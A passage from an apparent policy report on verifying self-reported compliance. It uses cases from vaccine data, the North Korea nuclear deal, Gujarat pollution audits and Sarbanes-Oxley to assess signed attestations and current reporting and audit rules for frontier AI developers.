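By 2014 Gavi had replaced the original scheme and made a lasting change to what counted as evidence. Fan and McQueston (2014) explained in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* that new guidelines required two household surveys every five years. A country whose coverage estimates differed by more than 5% had to explain the discrepancy and say how it would improve its data. Fan and McQueston welcomed this, but questioned whether surveys alone would improve the official figures or only show how bad they were.

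### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

Gavi at least had surveys of what it was paying for. Under a deal the United States made with North Korea, inspectors could see one route to a nuclear bomb very well but very little of another.

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) reproduces its terms. Within a month, North Korea would freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities, which could supply plutonium for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would monitor the freeze. In return, the United States would arrange:

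- deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy that the frozen reactors would have produced
- two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons material, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003

The oil was a recurring conditional payment that would continue until the first new reactor was finished. The reactors worked more like a large final payment, because North Korea would get their key nuclear components only after it fully complied with its inspection agreement.

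In 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a list of what it said was all its nuclear material. Inspectors then analysed samples from its plutonium facilities, and the results suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea did not have to let the IAEA check whether the declaration was accurate and complete until a significant part of the promised reactor project was finished. The United States had, in effect, accepted a doubtful report about past plutonium production in exchange for a halt to future production that inspectors could observe.

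The halt seems to have held. Inspectors lived near the main site at Yongbyon, and the IAEA's seals and cameras would have made it difficult to restart the reactor unnoticed. Uranium enrichment was easier to hide, because a centrifuge plant can make bomb material without a reactor and can fit inside an ordinary-looking building. Joel Wit, who coordinated the Framework at the State Department from 1995 to 2000, later said that Washington had known since 1998 about North Korean cheating on enrichment (quoted in the online entry *Agreed Framework*).

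In October 2002 an American delegation confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang with this accusation. The Americans reported that the officials had admitted to an enrichment programme, but North Korea denied making the admission. In November the consortium that supplied the oil decided to suspend deliveries from December. North Korea responded by announcing it would restart its reactor. It removed the IAEA's seals and cameras, and expelled the inspectors at the end of December. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then said it had reprocessed about 8,000 spent fuel rods that the freeze had kept in storage, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear device.

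The United States argues that North Korea broke the deal by secretly developing a second route to the bomb, uranium enrichment, while accepting oil for closing the first. The Framework committed North Korea to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment.

North Korea argues that it froze its reactors as promised and that the United States did not keep its own commitments. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002, too late to finish them by 2003. Oil shipments often arrived late. The Framework called for both sides to reduce barriers to trade within three months, but Washington did not substantially ease its sanctions until 2000. The United States had also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten North Korea with nuclear weapons, but in January 2002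 President George W. Bush described the country as part of an "axis of evil".

The text partly supports each side. It never mentions enrichment, and the commitment to "consistently take steps" towards implementing the 1992 declaration is vague. The American obligations are also vague, since 2003 was only a target date. But a secret enrichment programme would have defeated the main purpose of the deal, which late oil and slow construction would not have done. If Wit is right about 1998, North Korea's breach also came years before the oil stopped. The American delays make North Korea's behaviour easier to understand, because a recipient has less reason to wait for the final reward if it doubts the reward will come.

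How far North Korea's enrichment programme had advanced by 2002 is much less certain. In 2007 American intelligence officials said they were confident that the country had sought equipment for it but only moderately confident that the effort had continued. North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges in 2010, but it could have built the hall in the eight years since the Framework collapsed.

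In Wit's account, American officials kept sending oil for about four years after learning of the cheating, which was the behaviour Iklé had warned of. They were protecting the plutonium freeze, and events after 2002 suggest that it was worth protecting. The United States stopped paying because of enrichment, and North Korea then ended the freeze it had been observing and resumed making plutonium.

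Continuing the payments would also have done harm, because North Korea would have learned that it could collect 500,000 tons of oil a year while breaking the agreement in any way that inspectors could not see. Separate payments for plutonium and enrichment might have helped, because the United States could then have withheld one and continued the other. But the United States would still have needed a way to find out whether North Korea was enriching uranium.

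### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat is the cleanest of the four cases because researchers changed the rules for a random half of the factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

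Since 1996 the most polluting plants had been required to submit a yearly report by a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollution in the air and water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the client. The auditor's signature was therefore less independent than James Hastie's countersignature on Radama's certificates, since Radama did not pay Hastie's salary.

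The system had many safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use, so it barely reviewed them. A proper audit at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants said they paid about 24,000, roughly $480. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

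Duflo and colleagues enrolled 473 plants and gave 233 of them a different system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

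The other 240 plants kept the old arrangement. Late in the second year, the engineers also took their own readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results.

Audits under the old system were as unreliable as people had suspected. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the engineers' readings put only 19% there. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one in that band, because it shows compliance without being suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

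Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Duflo and colleagues also looked at firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants that paid it directly, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms volunteering for the new system.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings normally vary. This average improvement was modest and came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment if reports were honest. The regulator already punished serious violations when it had evidence, and in the year before the experiment it had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in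 ten.

Honest auditors reduced pollution because a regulator stood ready to act on their reports, which limits how far the result applies elsewhere. A payer that ignores findings of breach, as the mainland might, would get more accurate reports but perhaps no better behaviour. The experiment also could not affect plants that stayed out of the audit system, and around 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit in a typical year.

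Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody rechecks, and an auditor who faces rechecks but depends on clients would still profit from a reputation for leniency. They found some non-experimental evidence that accuracy bonuses helped in the second year. Even with all four changes, some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

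### What made the false reports discoverable

In all four cases, the most useful evidence came from observing the activity rather than from checking the paperwork more carefully, but the delays were very different.

| Report or omission | What contradicted it | Time before it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no CFC-11 production | Measurements of the gas in the air | About five years |
| Children immunised with DTP3 | Household surveys | Up to eight years |
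| No declared uranium enrichment | Intelligence on North Korea's activities | Known to US officials from 1998, public in 2002 |
| Pollution within the legal limit | Repeat samples at the same plant | Usually about ten days |

The fast result in Gujarat was possible because rechecks were part of the system from the start. Auditors could expect someone to repeat one reading in five soon after the original. In the other cases, atmospheric scientists and survey teams collected data for broader purposes, and someone later noticed that it disagreed with the official figures. That kind of evidence costs the payer little, but it may arrive after years of undeserved payments.

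An undeclared activity is usually harder to find than a false number because inspectors don't know where to look. CFC-11 was an exception because the gas reached instruments in Hawaii even if a foam factory hid from officials in Beijing. A small enrichment plant gives off much less that can be detected from a distance, and the cameras at Yongbyon monitored a different activity. The IAEA was more successful with North Korea's 1992 declaration because it could compare a specific claim with material from a site that inspectors were allowed to visit.

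Outside measurements were also better at catching large misreporting than small. Montzka and colleagues could detect an extra 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, but their margin of error was 5,000 tonnes, so a factory making 1,000 would probably have escaped notice. Household surveys could expose a country that claimed near-universal coverage when half its children had missed their doses, but would be much less reliable at catching one that added two percentage points to its coverage figure. A cheat who knows how precise the measurements are can stay within their margin of error, much as the auditors in Gujarat chose numbers just below the legal limit.

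A payer also has to know whom to hold responsible. Repeat samples traced false reports to a particular plant and auditor. Household surveys showed which country's figures were inflated, but not whether a nurse or a minister had inflated them. The first CFC-11 measurements traced the emissions only to a region of the world. Scientists needed another year and closer monitoring stations to trace them to two provinces, and they still could not name a factory.

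## What does a signature add when the statement cannot be checked?

Surveys, air samples and repeat measurements exposed the false reports to Gavi, the ozone fund and the regulator in Gujarat. Without such evidence, the payer has only the certificate. How much the payer can learn from it depends on what the signer would gain by lying and what the signer might lose.

### Why a free statement may carry no information

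Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates the idea with a company, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally. Rayco has a demanding job that suits an able worker and an undemanding job that suits a less able one. Only Sally knows which kind of worker she is, and Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. If Sally prefers the job that fits her, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can simply ask her.

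But suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will then say she is able even if she isn't, so Rayco learns nothing from it. In the example, Rayco gains 1 from an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from a less able Sally in the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. If Sally is equally likely to be able or less able, the undemanding job is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average and the demanding one 0.5, so Rayco offers her the undemanding job. An able Sally misses out on the better-paid job because she can't say anything that a less able Sally wouldn't also say.

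The cod certificate has the same problem, because the island wants its $10 million whether or not its boats fished. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) notes that if the receiver has two possible actions and the sender always wants the same one, no message is informative in equilibrium. An honest island can suffer from this as much as Sally does, because the mainland will refuse to pay any island if it thinks most of them cheat.

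Talk can be partly informative when the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker then reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose the island's minister reports the health of the cod stock on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the mainland uses the report to decide how long the ban should last. The island wants the mainland to believe the stock is 0.1 healthier than it is. In the standard version of the model, the minister can credibly say whether the stock is above or below 0.3, but nothing more precise. If the island wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, he could not credibly say anything about the stock's health.

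Real people are somewhat more honest than this. Farrell and Rabin cite experiments in which people who could talk while bargaining achieved larger gains from trade than theory allows when each side has private information. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. A payer may therefore learn a little from an unsupported certificate, especially if it knows the signer, but would be unwise to stake much money on the certificate.

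### What can make a false signature costly

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end, people can withhold information but cannot lie. A signature moves a statement away from the cheap-talk end if it gives the signer an added reason not to lie.

A signature can deter a breach most directly by exposing the signer to punishment for lying. Suppose the island's minister would personally gain $50,000 from signing a false certificate and has a 1% chance of being convicted for it. A punishment as bad for him as losing $5 million would deter him, and a long prison sentence may well be that bad. At the same 1% detection probability, the mainland would have to pay the island $48.4 million a year to deter the breach. Personal liability is much cheaper because the minister receives only a small part of the gain, and a legislature can lengthen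 a sentence without paying anyone.

Personal liability still depends on some chance of conviction and a court with power over the signer. The mainland cannot imprison the island's minister, so it is more useful between a government and a company on its own territory.

A signed statement can also require the signer to ask questions. A minister who has avoided talking to his harbourmasters can truthfully sign that he knows of no breach. If he must also certify that he asked each of them, he has to ask or lie. If he asks, a harbourmaster who wants to hide a breach has to deceive him, which is riskier than saying nothing.

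A signature also creates a record, so a prosecutor can show years later who made the claim, when, and in what words. That helps when evidence emerges slowly, as it might after someone sells a weapon design. Proving that a minister signed a false statement is often easier than proving that he ordered the fishing, although the prosecutor usually still has to show that he knew the statement was false.

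### Making confession worthwhile

If any admission ends the payments, an island that has already fished has a strong incentive to lie. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analysed a remedy in which people who confess receive a smaller penalty than people who get caught.

Suppose a factory that spills chemicals has a one-in-ten chance of paying a $100,000 fine, so its expected fine is $10,000. If the regulator offers to accept $9,900 from a factory that reports its own spill, reporting costs slightly less on average than staying silent. Spilling still costs the factory almost as much as before, so the deterrent hardly changes. Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits. The regulator doesn't have to spend money detecting those who confess, and people who confess face a certain penalty instead of the risk of a much larger one.

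The same approach could work for the cod agreement if the penalty for confessing is between $4 million and $5.4 million. If caught, the island would lose $6 million a year, the difference between the payment and the value of the fish. Those losses have a present value of $54 million, so with a one-in-ten chance of detection, staying silent costs $5.4 million on average. The island would therefore confess if the penalty were less than that. But if the penalty were less than $4 million, the island could fish every spring, confess every June and still make a profit.

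At a detection probability of 5%, silence costs only $2.7 million, and no penalty is both small enough to attract confessions and large enough to deter fishing. Such a penalty exists only above about 7.4%, and below that same probability the $10 million payment no longer deters the island. Leniency therefore doesn't help when the payment is already too small to deter fishing.

It is more useful for breaches that would happen anyway. A captain might disobey orders, or the spring catch might be worth $8 million one year. The mainland would then hear about the breach and could keep an agreement that is worth $20 million a year to it. But it would have to keep looking for unreported breaches as hard as before, because the island would confess only if it might otherwise be caught. The island would also have to trust the mainland not to use a confession as grounds for ending the agreement.

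### Executives' certificates under Sarbanes-Oxley

The U.S. Congress attached several of these consequences to company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 (U.S. Code, 2010) requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood.

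They also certify that they have designed internal controls to bring them important information from others in the company and evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days. Before signing, they must tell the auditors about any fraud involving managers, however small. An executive who avoids asking questions therefore risks making a false statement about the controls, even if he knows nothing about the accounts.

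Section 906 adds criminal penalties, set out in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, or up to twenty years and $5 million if he does so wilfully. Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the two executives must repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling its shares. The text does not require that they took part in the misconduct.

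Studies of the Act's effects are mixed. In the summer of 2002 regulators also ordered the heads of large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found little sign that investors cared. But Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that banks' share prices rose when their chief executives certified. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to assess, so investors may have learned more from a sworn statement.

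*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the Act, companies did less to flatter their earnings through accounting choices and more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. An executive can truthfully certify the resulting accounts. The change coincided with the rest of the Act and with the publicity around the scandals, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of the signature, but it suggests that a certificate pushes people towards conduct that its wording doesn't cover.

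HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation clinics, provides more direct evidence. Prosecutors said that its chief financial officer, Weston Smith, had helped to inflate its earnings since about 1997. Smith's colleague Bill Owens said at a later trial that on 5 August 2002, days after Sarbanes-Oxley became law, Smith told him he "just couldn't sign the certifications and was quitting" (Los Angeles Times, *HealthSouth’s Alleged Coverup Detailed*).

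Owens testified that he and the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, worked out how to change Smith's mind. They would end the fraud, blame the fall in earnings on new Medicare rules, and move Smith to a division with clean accounts. Owens proposed this to Smith while the two drove around for a couple of hours. The next day, after meeting Scrushy, Smith agreed to sign. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Finance Chief Says Scrushy Intimidated*, Smith testified that he had feared the new law's long prison terms, and that Scrushy told him they had all ridden in in the same pickup truck and would all ride out in it.

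Smith signed on 14 August. The report he certified overstated HealthSouth's cash by more than $300 million and its assets by about $1.5 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Former HealthSouth Chief Financial Officer Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2003). He was apparently the first person prosecutors charged with false certification under the Act.

Falsifying accounts was already a crime, yet Smith tried to leave only when he had to sign under the new law. The requirement clearly mattered to him, though we cannot tell from this case how much of the effect came from signing and how much from the longer sentences. It may also have hastened the end of the fraud, because HealthSouth soon announced lower earnings and a plan to split the company, which Owens said they had agreed to do. But Smith's certificate was false, and investors who relied on it in August did not find out until the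 following March.

Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five former finance chiefs testified against him, and fifteen former executives pleaded guilty. But the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts in June 2005, as CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reported. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had run the fraud and hidden it from him.

Lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant for the Act. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005), some attributed the acquittal to Scrushy's popularity with a local jury and pointed out that false certification was only one charge among many. Charna Sherman, a defence lawyer, thought it proved that the Act was weaker than Congress had intended. Both views are probably partly right. The jury could hardly convict Scrushy of knowingly certifying false accounts unless it was convinced he knew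 of the fraud, so his signature did little to help prosecutors with the hardest part of their case, proving that he knew. In 2009 an Alabama judge, applying the lower standard of proof in a civil suit, found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

### Defence contractors' yearly affirmations

American defence contractors sign certificates more like Radama's, because a false one puts the payment at risk. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 cybersecurity requirements. For years they scored themselves and sent the result to the Defense Department. Under a programme the department began writing into contracts in November 2025, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. Some contractors can still assess themselves, but many that handle more sensitive information also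 need an outside assessment every three years.

A contractor that knowingly makes a false statement to obtain government money can be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Under the Act, knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A contractor therefore cannot protect itself by not asking its engineers whether a statement is true, and the government has less to prove than it did against Scrushy. A private person who brings a successful case usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, which gives employees a reason to report their employer's false certifications.

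In 2025 the contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle one such case. In January 2021 it had reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The original score might have been an honest mistake, but the eleven-month delay after the consultant's finding is very hard to explain that way.

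Raytheon and the company that had bought its cybersecurity business paid $8.4 million in the same year over claims that Raytheon had used a non-compliant computer system for defence work. Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 after the government alleged that it had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. Neither settlement included an admission of liability. Whistleblowers started all three cases, and without them the signatures might have cost these organisations nothing. The cases concerned the older self-reported scores, and it is too early to know whether the yearly affirmations will make contractors more honest.

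The False Claims Act reduces damages for contractors that confess, but Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning suggests that the reduction is too small. A contractor that reports a violation within 30 days of learning of it, before any case has begun, and then cooperates may owe double the government's loss instead of triple. Ignoring other penalties, confessing is cheaper only if the contractor thinks its chance of getting caught is above two in three. The Justice Department can settle for less than double, which may explain why some contractors come forward. Aero Turbine and its private-equity owner, for example, paid $1.75 million in 2025 after receiving credit for reporting their own violations.

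### Does it matter where people sign?

All these arrangements rely on fear of punishment. Signing may also remind people to be honest, which would be cheaper than relying on punishment. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) claimed to find such an effect in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-Reports in Comparison to Signing at the End*. In its largest experiment, customers of a car insurer reported their mileage, which they had reason to understate because higher mileage meant higher premiums. Those who signed at the top of the form, before filling it in, supposedly reported about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

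The same researchers and two colleagues later tried to repeat the laboratory results in six new experiments, with several thousand participants in total. *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported no benefit from signing first. They also published the old insurance data. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated those data. The recorded mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around typical values. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

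The failed replication is good evidence that moving the signature line doesn't make people more honest. It does not settle whether people lie less when they have to sign at all, because it mainly compared signing first with signing last. A payer should still not rely on the layout of a form, instead of a penalty, to deter lying.

### Five signatures instead of one

Having more people sign a certificate can also strengthen it. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests at least five signatories from different divisions for the statements that organisations such as OpenAI would submit under a ban on certain AI research. He bases this on Sarbanes-Oxley. He ranks this measure sixth in priority among twelve ways to monitor declared organisations, below resident auditors and AI review of the organisation's code. He also suggests teaching researchers the rules and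 how to report violations, which would make it harder for a signatory to claim confusion about the rules.

Suppose a developer with five signatories breaks the ban, and each signatory who knows about the breach has a 20% chance of refusing to sign or reporting it. If all five know and decide independently, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one speaks up. The table compares this with two less favourable cases. In one, each signatory has only a 30% chance of knowing about the breach. In the other, all five know, but there is an 80% chance that the leadership has made sure in advance that everyone will sign.

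| Situation | 1 signatory | 5 signatories | 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All know and decide independently | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| Each has a 30% chance of knowing | 6% | 27% | 71% |
| Leadership probably controls them all | 4% | 13% | 20% |

Adding signatories can compensate for the chance that any one of them doesn't know about a breach, if enough of them sign and what each one knows is independent of what the others know, but it can't compensate for leadership's control over all of them. An order from leadership gives every signatory the same reason to sign, and a manager who can dismiss or promote signatories can also replace the one most likely to refuse. If leadership succeeds in getting everyone to sign a false statement 80% of the time, refusals will expose the breach at most 20% of the time, even with a thousand signatories.

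HealthSouth suggests that this kind of control is a serious problem. If each of fifteen executives had independently had a 5% chance per year of exposing the fraud, it would have had only about a 1% chance of lasting six years. The comparison is rough, because not all of them took part throughout, and frauds that collapse quickly rarely become famous. But the executives were plainly not independent. Smith described Scrushy as a "king" who humiliated subordinates who challenged him. The magazine CFO reported that Owens had recruited Smith to the company and was godfather to one of his children. Smith also married another of the company's senior finance executives, so a confession might have put his wife at risk.

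Wolitzky describes a way to get the truth from two informed advisers by threatening them with an outcome they both dislike if their accounts differ. In the cod example, the mainland could ask two island officials for separate certificates and stop the payment if the certificates differed. If one official tells the truth about a breach, the other gains nothing by lying, because the payment stops anyway. But if both lie, the island keeps the money. The threat works only if the officials can't coordinate, or if at least one doesn't benefit from the payment.

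More signatories also mean more false alarms. Suppose five island officials each have an independent 5% chance of exposing a breach, in addition to the one-in-ten chance that patrols lead to a finding. The detection probability rises to about 30%, and the payment needed to keep the island honest falls from $8.4 million to $5.5 million. But if each official also has a 1% chance of refusing to sign in an honest year, through error or a grudge, and the mainland treats every refusal as a breach, the required payment rises to $6.5 million. With twenty officials it is $6.4 million, so the extra fifteen add little benefit. The mainland would do better to treat a refusal as a reason to investigate.

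Scher judges that attestations would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, and the example of the five divisions supports him. A government running a secret AI project could keep it away from all five. The five employees would then sincerely believe the statements they signed, so no penalty for lying would deter them, and the people who knew about the project would never have to sign anything.

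## What must AI developers report today, and what do they lose if a report is false?

Scher's signatories would certify that their company had obeyed a ban on certain AI research, but that ban is only a proposal. As of December 2026, the main rules for developers of the most advanced models are the EU's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House. None caps training compute, forbids a training method or requires permission before a training run. They mostly require disclosure, though the EU can also keep a model off its market.

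### The EU's training-compute notice

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a report about training itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so many will know before training finishes that they will cross the threshold.

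Training can continue after the notice. The developer may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. Otherwise it has to test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, and give the Commission this documentation if asked.

The developer supplies the figure, but the Commission has been able to question it since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Testing a finished model may reveal little about how much compute went into it, so the documents would probably be more useful for checking the notice.

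These powers affect sales much more than training. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to notify that can arise before training ends. A company that kept a large model for its own use outside the EU would probably have nothing to report.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must:

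- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and follow it
- publish a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments and any outside evaluators' involvement
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months
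- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days

Training compute matters only for deciding whom the law covers. Developers don't have to disclose how much they used or publish a report on a model they never release. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model meets them.

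Nobody routinely checks the declarations. The Office of Emergency Services has to review incident reports, but SB 53 does not provide for inspections of developers. Employees are the most likely to expose a false statement, and the law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. If a company punishes one of them and the report contributed to that decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Unlike a whistleblower under the False Claims Act, the employee gets no share of any penalty.

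SB 53 could restrict training in one indirect way, by requiring developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company's framework promised to halt training when a model reached some dangerous capability, the company would break the law by continuing. However, it can lift this restriction whenever it wants by rewriting the framework, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

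New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

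The statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The law doesn't let officials reject it because a training run looks dangerous, so it doesn't work as a licence to train. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office has the authority to make rules. That authority covers additional reporting requirements, so the office could probably ask developers to report their training compute without a new law.

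### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, contains most of the same duties and adds a yearly independent audit starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift away from relying solely on self-reported compliance. New York's bill also originally required outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill.

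Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether the developer has followed the rules on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. Auditors can see whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to read on site and forbid note-taking. The lead auditor then signs a report that states whether the developer "substantially complied" and explains any material deviations.

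This is the only signed statement about compliance that any of the three state laws requires. An April 2024 version of an earlier bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The governor vetoed the final bill that September. The current laws penalise the company, so an executive who approves a false statement does not personally risk a fine or prison under them.

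Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there, and can look for a more lenient one the following year. The law doesn't provide for random assignment of auditors or repeat checks, and it doesn't require auditors to search for training runs the developer has not declared.

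State officials will see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, even if officials ask for access to the report itself.

### The White House accord

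On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models during training and deployment, a team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

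The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not legally binding, has no penalties, and names no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also doesn't specify what auditors must test. The companies have to monitor their models' capabilities during training, but they haven't agreed to stop at any particular level.

The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,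 notes that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December hiring deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each let outsiders work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

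OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. Even a short delay could matter if the report concerned a model OpenAI was about to release.

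An assessor with an employee's access might notice an undeclared project that an auditor reading selected documents would miss. But the comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates an assessor's power, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR can publish what it finds, subject to redaction, but it cannot fine Anthropic. Companies also grant this access voluntarily, so an assessor who embarrassed one might worry about not being invited back. James Hastie had a similar conflict of interest at Radama's court.

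### How large are the penalties?

| Regime | Who checks | What counts as a false statement | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, when it chooses | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a Commission request, whether intentional or negligent | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | No routine check | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | $1 million per violation |
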